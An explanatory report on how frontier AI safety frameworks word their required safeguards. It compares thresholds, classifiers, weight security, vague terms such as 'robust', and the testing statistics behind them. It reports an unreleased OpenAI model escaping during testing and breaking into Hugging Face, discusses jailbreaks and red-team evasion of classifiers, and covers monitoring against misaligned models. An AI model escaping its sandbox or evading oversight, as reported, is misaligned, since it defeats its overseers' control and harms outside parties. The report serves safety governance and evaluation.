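# How Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Specify the Safeguards They Require

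## What are required safeguards, and where do frameworks set them out?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds the most capable AI models explains how it will manage their most serious risks. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and highly autonomous AI systems. A few also cover other harms, such as large-scale unlawful discrimination.

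The core of a typical framework is the developer's promise to put stronger protections around a model if it turns out to be capable of certain dangerous things. These protections, such as encryption or software that blocks dangerous requests, are the required safeguards. Some descriptions of them are much more precise than others, and outsiders often have little besides the text to hold a company to.

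### How frameworks came about

METR, a nonprofit research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September (METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). In December, OpenAI (2023) published a "beta" version of its own, which it called a "living document" for tracking catastrophic risks and protecting against them. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

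The practice became close to an industry norm four days after Google DeepMind's document appeared, when sixteen companies signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver of South Korea, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu of China. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which the risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also agreed to explain how it would identify and implement mitigations to keep risk within those thresholds, and to keep checking that the mitigations were adequate. The text's two examples of mitigations are changing how the system behaves and "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". The companies also agreed not to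 develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risk below the thresholds.

The Seoul text sets stricter requirements for thresholds than for safeguards. Companies must illustrate their thresholds with specific examples of intolerable situations, and it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The text has no matching sentence for mitigations. On a plain reading, a company can meet this part of the commitment by describing how it will choose mitigations, without committing to any particular one. It may also withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

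The deadline had an effect, as seven developers published their first framework in February 2025, the month of the French summit, according to the dates in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute has collected every public version of the frameworks. Zhu's count from September 2026, the newest available, includes twelve developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR had named the same twelve in December 2025. Four companies have joined the original sixteen signatories, and a sizeable minority of the twenty had not kept their promise by then. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. IBM had instead summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

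### If a model can do this, the developer owes that

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes these frameworks as having an "if-then" structure with two thresholds. The first is a capability threshold, a level of ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. The second is the level of risk remaining after safeguards are applied that is low enough for the developer to go ahead.

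Help with making biological weapons is the clearest example. OpenAI's framework sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it when it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice (someone with a basic relevant technical background), enabling them to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same person could do using the tools available in 2021. To test whether a model has reached this threshold, a developer might compare its answers to long biology questions with those of experts, or run an uplift trial, which measures how much better novices do at a task with the model's help.

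Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company will not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. A model reaches a second, higher threshold, "Critical", if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it could create a biological threat from start to finish without a human. At that level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

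Other developers draw a similar line. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, for instance, set its first weapons threshold at significant help to people with roughly an undergraduate science degree. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI wrote that it expected its upcoming models to reach High. It pointed out that the skills useful to a drug researcher, such as predicting chemical reactions or guiding an experiment, could also help someone recreate a pathogen. In OpenAI's view, the difficulty of getting into a laboratory and obtaining the materials still protects the public, though not absolutely.

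The Frontier Model Forum sees a practical advantage in if-then commitments because developers need not pay for safeguards before a danger exists, yet have a trigger for acting once it approaches. But under such commitments, developers often specify safeguards before they have the model those safeguards will have to contain.

### Security safeguards and deployment safeguards

Most required safeguards fall into two families. One is security safeguards, which protect the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and the systems that hold them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot take the copy back. To prevent theft, a developer can encrypt the weights in storage, limit access to a handful of employees, and require a second person to approve each access. It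 can also cap the amount of data that leaves its servers, so that a file as large as a frontier model could not be copied out quickly.

Deployment safeguards protect against misuse of a model that people can already access. A common one is a classifier, a separate program (often a small AI model) that reads requests and answers and blocks those on dangerous topics, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. xAI has described a filter for biological-weapons topics in its framework. Developers also monitor usage across many conversations, because a patient user can break a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces. They can restrict the most sensitive biology help to users whose identity and workplace they have checked.

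In the biological weapons case, misuse safeguards and security controls prevent the same harm in different ways. A classifier on OpenAI's servers can keep the public version from coaching a novice through the work, but it has no effect on a stolen copy run elsewhere. Security controls make the weights harder to steal but don't limit what the public version will help users do. The two kinds of safeguard can also be required at different times. At the High threshold, OpenAI requires misuse safeguards before deployment but "appropriate security controls" already during development, since a thief can take a model that the company has never released. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download gives up the protections that depend on its own servers.

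METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks and weight security in eleven, all but Naver's. It found capability thresholds in only nine, so more frameworks include safeguards than clearly define what triggers them. METR checked only whether a topic appears, so a framework with one loose sentence on security counts the same as one with several pages.

The third family of safeguards is newer and less developed. It addresses misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, rather than misuse by a person, as in the biological weapons case. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's measures by stage. Researchers keep a new model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment; the company tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely while staff use it; and after release the company guards against both misuse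 and misalignment. METR's December 2025 table of the threats each framework covers lists misalignment or loss of control for only three developers: Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI. That is probably a slight undercount, because OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards against a misaligned model that evades human oversight.

An incident in 2026 showed how immature these measures were. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped during testing and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company has since required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word)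 and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. This monitoring requires about 20% more computing. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023.

### Where the promises are written down

Developers make some of their promises in companion documents rather than in the framework itself. Anthropic's policy used to contain a detailed expectation of independent security testing by "expert red-teamers", specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Zhu found that version 3.0, in February 2026, removed this passage. The closest remaining statement is in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document introduced in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). There Anthropic writes, more briefly, that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently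 reviewed". OpenAI (2026) also published a second document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit the new laws in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

Developers also publish system cards, reports that accompany a new model and describe its tests and protections. These can be far more concrete than a framework, but they record what the developer did for one model at one date and do not by themselves commit the developer to doing the same for the next model.

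Required safeguards can also change from one version of a framework to the next. Anthropic alone issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Zhu compared successive versions of several frameworks with the developers' own accounts of the changes. Those accounts omitted or only partly explained about 71% of 34 substantive changes to mitigation commitments and 55% of 29 changes to security commitments. Zhu did much of the coding with a language model and had no second human coder, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, a reader who relies on a company's summary of its revisions is likely to miss changes in the safeguards.

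### Who relies on the text

Regulators have an interest in how frameworks specify safeguards, now that both California and the European Union attach legal duties to frameworks, and so do developers' own employees. Anthropic has a policy for staff who want to report noncompliance with its framework, but they can use it with confidence only if the framework makes clear what counts as noncompliance. A vaccine company that builds its research tools on a model will want to know whether a biology classifier will block its work. Investors care about safeguards because they add costs and may cause delays, as the 20% overhead of OpenAI's monitoring suggests. Members of the public bear the risk without any contract with the developer, and most will never see more than the published text.

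These readers need a clear statement of the required safeguards as well as a clear threshold. Suppose two developers adopt OpenAI's High threshold for biology word for word, and each promises only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk once a model reaches it. Both then announce that a model has reached it. The first developer screens every conversation with a classifier, vets biologists individually and requires two people to approve any access to the weights. The second trains its model to decline obviously harmful requests and stores the weights under ordinary company access rules. Both declare the risk sufficiently minimized. An outsider knows when the duty began but cannot show from the text that the second developer has broken its promise.

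*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, similarly complains that the same phrase in the real document could be the standard for any dangerous level of capability, so it gives readers almost no information about what this level requires. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve developers and concluded that vague commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or check afterwards whether it did what it promised. They calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median. Several developers have published fuller frameworks since then, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still judged that the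 documents have "weak teeth".

Developers' promises to halt deployment also depend on the safeguards. By METR's count, nine of the twelve developers set conditions under which they would halt a deployment, typically when they cannot put adequate mitigations in place. Outsiders need to know what counts as an adequate mitigation to judge when a company should have stopped.

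## What must a text say for an outsider to know what has to be built?

An outsider can hold a developer to a safeguard clause only if the wording settles four questions:

1. What must exist?
2. How strong must it be, against which attacker, and by which test?
3. From when must it be in place, and for which models?
4. Who decides that the developer has met the requirement, and what evidence do others get to see?

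OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk settles when the duty begins, but not what the company must build or how well it must work.

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, advises developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, ideally with the attackers they have in mind and any assumptions. Developers should then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is enough. As a starting point, the institute suggests turning a rule for users, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, into a rule that safeguards "must prevent" users from carrying out such attacks. This moves the duty from the user to the developer, but it doesn't specify how reliably the safeguards must work or how determined a user they must stop.

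*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes grading whole frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, including whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. It concedes that many of these criteria are hard to measure objectively. The four questions are easier to apply because a reader can ask them about a single sentence without first deciding whether the whole framework would work.

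### Five ways to specify a safeguard

The most direct approach is for the framework to name a measure that the developer must build or carry out, such as encrypting the weights in storage. An auditor can then check whether the developer has done so. The developer can instead promise an outcome, such as that a novice will be unable to get useful help with a biological weapon. This lets engineers choose their own methods and change them as attacks change, but nobody can check the promise without a test.

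Some clauses describe only a process in which the company assesses the risk, consults its experts and approves suitable protections. The company can follow every step and still choose weak protections. Other clauses incorporate a requirement by reference to another document, such as a security standard, and are only as clear as that document. Finally, some clauses use deferred specification, in which the developer promises to define the safeguard later, usually when the dangerous capability is near. Outsiders have no safeguard to assess until the developer defines it.

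Regulators of dangerous industries faced this choice long before AI developers did. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they target one component of a problem or the whole problem. A named measure requires a means and targets one component. *Coglianese NAS Regulatory Design Presentation*, by the legal scholar Coglianese, gives the example of an order to install a hazard warning sign in certain colours. An outcome target also addresses one component, but requires an end. A process clause requires a means aimed at the whole problem, as when a regulator tells a food processor to assess its own safety risks and plan how to reduce them.

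The remaining combination is a general duty to avoid catastrophe, with a penalty if one happens. "Sufficiently minimize the risk" looks much like a general duty, but a voluntary framework doesn't carry the penalty. Such duties also have much of their effect after an accident, when a court can review what the company did, so they are poorly suited to harms that a framework is supposed to prevent from happening even once. Incorporation by reference and deferred specification fall outside this scheme because they concern where and when the developer writes the requirement down, and the requirement itself could be of any type.

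*Management-Based Regulation*, a study of food safety, industrial safety and environmental rules, concludes that process rules can work well when firms differ from one another and regulators struggle to monitor results. Both conditions arguably hold for AI developers. But process rules do not require any specific result, and they often give firms "considerable latitude", according to the National Academies' *Summary Assessment*. An outsider can therefore learn that a company followed a process clause, for example by holding every meeting it promised, without knowing what the company built.

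Outcome targets can fail in a different way. *A System for Effective Rule Design*, published in The Regulatory Review, points out that a firm may meet a required result on paper but evade the spirit of the rule, because nobody is watching how it got there. A good clause will therefore often name a measure and set a target for how well it must work. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that developers usually commit to "developing" safeguards instead of specifying them in advance.

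### Pairing a risk threshold with a safeguard threshold

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more exact method, which draws on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and uses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a measurable stand-in for how well the safeguards work. For deployment safeguards, it could be the success rate of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) on a standard test, or the number of jailbroken conversations per month.

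The developer sets one threshold for a model's capabilities and another for its safeguards, and a model that reaches the first must meet the second. In an invented example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must be protected at security level 3. The research organisation RAND defines five such levels for protecting model weights, ranked by the attackers each should stop. The requirement is meant to keep the chance of the model causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year.

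That last figure is the risk tolerance, the amount of risk the developer has agreed not to exceed. Once any two of the three are fixed, so is the third. If a model becomes more capable and its safeguards stay the same, the developer is accepting more risk. Campos and colleagues argue that developers who state no tolerance still set one through the safeguards they choose, but that most outsiders cannot work out what it is. In aviation, the regulator sets the tolerance at fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

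A control threshold also lets a developer decide how much protection it needs before choosing how to provide it. Nobody has a reliable way to get from a hacking score to a yearly probability of damage. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts but acknowledge that this remains hard. The pairing would still be useful, because an outsider who thinks the damage estimate is guesswork could check whether the model scored 60% and whether an auditor had confirmed security level 3. Under the proposal, a developer that cannot reach the required level would stop development until it can.

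### One duty in five versions

Suppose a company wants to promise a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons. It could word the promise in any of the following ways, none of which comes from a real framework.

1. "We will put robust protections in place against biological misuse."
2. "Before each release, our safety team will assess the risk of biological misuse and approve suitable protections, such as a classifier."
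3. "Before we release a model that has reached our High threshold in biology, we will run a classifier on every request and answer to block help with biological weapons."
4. "Before we release a model that has reached our High threshold in biology, we will run a classifier on every request and answer. It will stop novices from getting help with biological weapons, even if they try to evade it."
5. "Before we release a model that has reached our High threshold in biology, we will run a classifier on every request and answer. Fewer than 1% of attempts by people with a biology degree, but no weapons training, will get useful help with a fixed list of weapons tasks. An outside laboratory will run the attempts, grade the answers and publish the counts. We will release the model only if the results support the 1% figure at 95% confidence, and the laboratory will repeat the test every six months."

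| Version | What must exist? | How strong, against whom, by which test? | From when, for which models? | Who decides, on what evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robust protections | Unclear | "Robust" | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2. Process only | An assessment and an approval; the classifier is optional | Whatever the team finds suitable | Before each release, all models | The company's safety team; no published evidence |
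| 3. Named measure | A classifier on all requests and answers | Unclear | Before release, models at High | Unclear |
| 4. Outcome target | The same classifier | Must stop novices who try to evade it; no test | Before release, models at High | Unclear |
| 5. Testable target | The same classifier | Under 1% of attempts by people with a biology degree; a test at 95% confidence | Before release, models at High, with a new test every six months | An outside laboratory; published counts |

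The third version improves on the first two because a company that released a High model without a classifier would clearly have broken its commitment. But a classifier that catches one dangerous request in ten would satisfy it. The fourth version rules out such a weak classifier in principle, yet the company and a critic could look at the same few successful attacks and disagree about whether novices had been "stopped". Only the fifth version specifies in advance which result would resolve that disagreement.

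### Where the figure of 299 attempts comes from

If the classifier stops every attempt, it needs about 299 attempts to pass the fifth version's test. A classifier that lets through exactly 1% of attempts has a 0.99ⁿ chance of stopping n in a row. The laboratory needs enough attempts that such a classifier would have at most a 5% chance of stopping them all. So 0.99ⁿ must be 0.05 or less, which means n must be at least log 0.05 ÷ log 0.99, or 298.07, which rounds up to 299.

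*Pass-Fail Testing* (Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues, 2009) gives the general formula for the number of trials needed, worked out for equipment that detects contraband. People tend to underestimate this number. A hundred clean trials give only about 63% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% (Sleeper, 2009, *Pocket Stats, part 3*). For 95% confidence in that 1% target, one successful attack raises the number of attempts needed from 299 to 473. A target of 0.1% would take 2,995 clean attempts. Gilliam and colleagues warn that very strict targets can require impossibly many trials, in which case a tester has to find another method.

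The company must also say what the 1% is a percentage of. If it means 1% of attempts, an attacker who tries 299 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, where one method got a single try at each request and the other got 392. With 392 tries, a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success.

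The result also depends on the grader. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems. An automated grader is right 80% of the time on both but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so it measures success rates of 60% and 46%. Medical researchers have a similar problem with side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that anyone who reads "zero events" ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the laboratory's grader misses half of all successful attacks, 299 attempts with no recorded success support only the claim that the success rate is below 2%.

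### Why attackers who adapt break the arithmetic

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. That is reasonable for a scanner checking a random series of suitcases, but much less so for people, who learn from each refusal. An attacker can reword a blocked question, split it into pieces or ask it in another language, so the hundredth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first.

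The extreme case is a universal jailbreak, a method that turns almost any blocked question into one the model will answer. Its discovery may raise the success rate from close to zero to close to 100%, and nobody could have predicted this from the 299 earlier failures. A laboratory can't solve the problem by running 299 variations on one trick, since they will mostly succeed or fail together.

Attackers also look for weaknesses outside the safeguard. Anthropic paid outsiders to try to break a prototype classifier, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the successful attacks mostly exploited the rules for grading answers instead of the classifier. The payment rules may also have made the classifier look stronger than it was. Participants received their money once they had extracted half the detail that an unprotected model would give, so they had less reason to look for a more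 powerful attack.

One remedy is to count people instead of attempts. The laboratory could give each tester two weeks, let them adapt as much as they like, and record only whether they succeeded. If the testers don't share methods, their results are much closer to independent. But two weeks each for 299 testers is about eleven and a half years of work, which few companies would pay for every six months. The test would also miss what happens after release, when one successful user can post the method online for everyone else.

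In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) measure the effort needed to evade safeguards. A red team, people hired to break the safeguards, works through a set of harmful requests that experts have chosen to represent the routes to harm. For each red-team member, the developer plots the time spent on evasion against the number of requests fulfilled, then estimates how many real attackers would spend that much time. They define the attacker as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count only projects that last more than two weeks. The red team has to be at least as capable as that attacker, and it keeps working after release because the pool of adversaries grows.

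A company could turn this approach into a clause promising, for example, that no member of an outside team of twenty, with eighty hours each, will get useful answers to more than five of fifty listed tasks. Anyone with the results could check whether the company kept that promise, without assuming anything about independence. Keeping it would show only that these twenty people failed in the time they had, which is a more modest conclusion than "below 1%" but probably closer to what this kind of test can show.

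### Precision is different from strength

A clause can be exact and still offer little protection. "We encrypt the weights at rest" means that someone who steals a disk cannot read the stored files, and an auditor can confirm this. But the encryption does not stop an employee who is authorised to decrypt the weights from copying them. In a hypothetical example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a tester defines unsafe behaviour as any answer that contains the word "hibiscus". Every grader would agree on the score, but it would not measure safety.

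A commitment can also be very demanding but vague. Taken literally, a promise to prevent "any meaningful help with biological weapons, whoever the user is" would require a company to stop experts and governments as well as novices. But without a definition of "meaningful" or a test for it, an outsider couldn't show that the company had failed.

Even the fifth version of the classifier promise has a gap, because a company could pass the test by blocking every question about biology. The prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers* was robust but refused far too many requests, though Anthropic's later versions produced far fewer false alarms. The clause therefore needs a second figure that limits the share of legitimate requests the classifier may block.

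The test also doesn't establish that 1% is low enough. That depends on how many people will try, how often, and how much harm one success could do, which is why Campos and colleagues want developers to derive such figures from a stated risk tolerance. Still, critics can challenge a weak clause more easily if it is exact. If it requires only encryption at rest, they can point out that this doesn't address insiders and press the company to require a second person's approval for access to the weights. If the company has promised only "robust protections", they first have to find out what it built.

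## What do words like "robust", "appropriate" and "industry-standard" commit a developer to?

Even a vague word commits a developer to something. A company that left its model weights on an open web server could not call its security "appropriate". But it could use the word for a wide range of security between that and good protection. Each of these words implies a comparison, since a safeguard is robust against some attack, appropriate to some risk or standard for some industry. How much the word commits the developer to depends on whether the developer specifies that attack, risk or industry.

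### "Appropriate" and "commensurate"

The June 2026 edition of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* says that the company "has implemented appropriate information security standards". It ties these to two outside security schemes and lists encryption of model weights, access based on an employee's role, and real-time monitoring for unauthorised transfers. Removing "appropriate" would not change what the sentence commits xAI to. An unencrypted copy of the weights would contradict the list, but neither the list nor the word "appropriate" settles whether role-based access could extend to a thousand employees. The sentence also describes what xAI has already done, so it could be false, but on its own it doesn't commit xAI to doing the same next year.

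According to METR, an earlier version of this sentence, in xAI's 2025 risk management framework, described the company's security as sufficient to keep critical model information from being "stolen by a motivated non-state actor". Under that wording, a successful theft by a criminal gang would clearly have been a breach. The new version replaces this result with measures that an auditor can check more easily. A separate "Security Goal" document, which xAI will maintain and review at least once a year, will cover the attackers, including state-sponsored ones, but the framework doesn't commit xAI to any particular degree of protection against state-sponsored attackers.

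"Appropriate" weakens a commitment more in the phrase "as appropriate". xAI lists three safeguards against misuse (training models to refuse, instructions built into the system, and filters for weapons topics) and says it will design and deploy them "as appropriate", which makes each one optional. If xAI released a model without the filters, it could say they weren't appropriate for that model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most developers attach this phrase, or "may consider", to significant actions such as pausing development.

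"Commensurate" commits a developer to slightly more, because it implies that protection rises with danger. xAI promises "commensurate safeguards" at the bottlenecks of a harmful plan, the steps where a malicious user most needs help. It would break this promise if it guarded a more dangerous step less heavily than a minor one. But the word sets neither a starting level of protection nor a rate of increase, so a company could start with very little protection, double it whenever the risk doubles, and still keep the promise.

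Both words also let a developer weigh cost without mentioning it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, is unusually explicit about cost. For models at its highest risk level, "Critical", Meta will tighten access to the weights to prevent theft and tampering "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The clause for the level below has no such limit. Meta would breach the "Critical" clause by skipping a cheap and well-understood measure, but whether an expensive one is "practicable" depends on accounts that only Meta can see.

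### "Robust"

A robust safeguard keeps working when someone tries to defeat it, so a developer who uses the word needs to specify the attacker and the amount of effort. In a passage that METR reproduces, OpenAI requires "robust and effective safeguards" before it deploys a model that has reached its High threshold. A classifier that failed whenever a user switched to French would clearly not be robust, but developers could disagree about one that a skilled team can defeat after three weeks of work. One developer could call it robust because it stops nearly all amateurs, and another could refuse to release the model.

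Meta requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" against attacks that are realistic for the way it releases a model. If people can reach the model only through Meta's servers, the company assumes competent adversaries who use the best available jailbreaks. If it publishes the weights, it also assumes adversaries who can retrain the model. Refusal training that a short retraining run would undo therefore fails the standard for published weights, however well it works in Meta's own apps. Meta doesn't specify how often an attack may succeed before a safeguard stops being "sufficiently" robust.

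Developers can also use "robust" when stating an aim. xAI states an "objective" that its models will resist manipulation "robustly". A model that gives in to a simple trick falls short of that objective, but xAI breaks no commitment as long as the company is still pursuing it.

### A comparator that already exists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "robust" more informatively, by comparing safeguards with an existing system. It requires classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic has published research on those initial classifiers. It would breach the commitment if it removed its classifiers or replaced them with a version that let through more of the same attacks. In principle, a tester could settle a dispute by running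 the old and new versions against the same attacks and grading the answers in the same way. Anthropic reserves the right to change the specifics but promises "equally or more robust measures over time", with updates in its public Risk Reports.

Anthropic's promise is still unclear in places. "Initial" could mean the prototype that Anthropic paid outsiders to attack or the version it first deployed. The choice of attacks used in the comparison matters more. If someone discovered a technique that defeated the old and new classifiers equally well, the new one would still be at least as robust as the old one, so Anthropic would have kept its promise even though the protection had failed. Outsiders also can't run the comparison without access to both systems.

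A fixed comparator also doesn't become stricter as models grow more capable and each failure becomes potentially more harmful. For models that could help a well-resourced team design new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections "at least as strong" as its existing ones to a wider set of uses. In the same table, it recommends that the industry as a whole meet a higher standard for such models. The comparator therefore sets a minimum level of protection without establishing whether that level is sufficient.

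Anthropic uses another point of comparison for models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. It plans to improve its internal red team until it is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Someone could check this by comparing what the two groups find on the same system, without having to define a "strong" red team.

### "Highly unlikely"

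G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has four security levels. At the second, in the text that METR quotes, it should be "highly unlikely" that a malicious individual or organisation, including a state-sponsored one, could obtain the model weights. "Highly unlikely" has no number or time period attached. If it means a 1% chance of theft each year, the chance over five years is about 5%. At 5% each year, the five-year chance is about 23%, which few people would call highly unlikely.

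This kind of promise is hard to refute, because unlikely things sometimes happen. If G42's security left a 2% chance of theft in a given year and a thief succeeded in the first, G42 could fairly say it had been unlucky. A theft would be twenty times as likely if the true figure were 40%, so it would be strong evidence, though not proof, that G42 had broken its promise. A year without a theft is much weaker evidence that G42 kept it, since that would happen 98% of the time at the lower risk and 60% of the time at the higher. Outsiders would learn more by looking at the controls. A shared password on the server that holds the weights, for example, would clearly break the promise even if nobody had stolen anything.

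The controls that G42 lists make its requirements harder to interpret. On the summary page for G42's *Frontier AI Safety Framework*, the second level includes access controls, red-teaming and simulated attacks, while encryption appears only at the third. It is doubtful that the second-level controls alone would make theft by a state-sponsored group highly unlikely, and the page doesn't make clear whether the list or the required result takes priority. The third and fourth levels also require nearly identical results, as both call for security that resists concerted attempts supported by state programmes.

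Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which newer versions have replaced, used the same phrase but also specified a method. Anthropic had to show through red-teaming that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently extract seriously dangerous help. The policy still didn't define the probability, but outsiders knew what kind of evidence Anthropic had to provide.

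### "Moderate"

Meta will deploy a model at its High level only if safeguards "reduce risk to that of a moderate or lower model". It defines a moderate model as one that could not "substantially contribute" to any of its listed routes to catastrophe. Substantially contributing means being "a material factor" in the outcome, but Meta does not define "material". If Meta's own tests showed that a model with its safeguards in place could guide a small group through making a chemical weapon, releasing it would clearly breach this commitment. If the model would save the group six months on a two-year project, whether releasing it is a breach depends on what Meta considers material.

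Meta also gives an example with numbers, which is more informative than the definition. BioTIER tests whether models refuse questions that could support the development of biological weapons. Meta's illustrative criteria for release include safe responses to at least 80% of these questions, and to at least 40% under a typical set of attacks. A model could therefore give unsafe answers to one question in five when asked plainly, and to three in five under attack, and still meet both figures, which few readers would guess from the word "moderate".

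Meta offers these figures as an example, says it may raise them for more dangerous models, and also requires other evidence. Some of the questions may matter much less than others. xAI's 2025 framework set a limit that looks far stricter, allowing answers to fewer than one in twenty restricted biology and chemistry questions, but it used different questions. The section on these weapons in xAI's June 2026 version gives no figure.

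### "Industry-standard" and "best practice"

OpenAI describes its security for High models as a combination of "industry best practices" and its own innovations, and G42 describes its whole framework as "built on industry best practices". These phrases set a clear requirement where many firms follow the same practice and outsiders know what it is. Many industries encrypt sensitive files and require more than a password to log in, so a developer that did neither would be in breach. But common practice at banks and online shops doesn't establish a standard for protecting a file that a foreign intelligence service might want.

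The industry standard is hard to find for protections specific to frontier AI. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, calls these protections "nascent". It catalogues options that the Forum's members use or are still researching, along with their known limitations, and doesn't cover organisational security. Checking whether a developer's classifier falls below the industry standard would require comparable results from its competitors, and few firms publish their practice in enough detail to provide them.

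Developers can also change the benchmark themselves. If only four companies have models at a given level of capability, each of them is a quarter of the industry, so a company that cuts its monitoring lowers the standard by which others will judge it. If all four cut back together, each remains in line with industry practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises the same concern about developers that measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards weaken collectively. Anthropic avoids this problem by using its own first classifiers as the comparator, because they won't get worse when a competitor weakens its safeguards.

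When one company develops a much better classifier, a competitor that has changed nothing may also no longer be following "best practice", and its framework is unlikely to specify how soon it must catch up. "Best practice" requires a company to match the leading firm, while "standard practice" requires it to match only a typical one.

The December 2025 edition of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cited "industry best practices from the Frontier Model Forum" as a benchmark, with red-teaming protocols as an example. The June 2026 version drops the phrase from that sentence but keeps the two standards named beside it. This removed little information, because the phrase had never identified a particular document or date.

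### What two US courts made of "reasonable" security

American courts have had to decide how much a similar word, "reasonable", requires of companies that hold personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Since 2005 it has used that law against companies with poor data security.

The Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) concerned a hotel group whose systems hackers broke into three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let its hotels store card details in readable text, that one hotel's system used "micros" as both user name and password, and that the company failed to use firewalls to separate the hotels' systems from its own network and the internet. The FTC put the fraud losses at $10.6 million or more. Wyndham argued that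 it never had fair notice of what security the law required.

The federal appeals court rejected the argument. A civil law on economic activity fails to give fair notice only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all". Wyndham had no right to "ascertainable certainty" about which practices the FTC expected, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Third Circuit to Wyndham Part I* (2015). It was enough that the company could have foreseen that its conduct might fail the test in the statute. A practice fails that test if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC had also published a guidebook recommending security measures, and had brought similar cases before the attacks. The court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so it took the allegations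 as true and did not find that Wyndham had broken the law.

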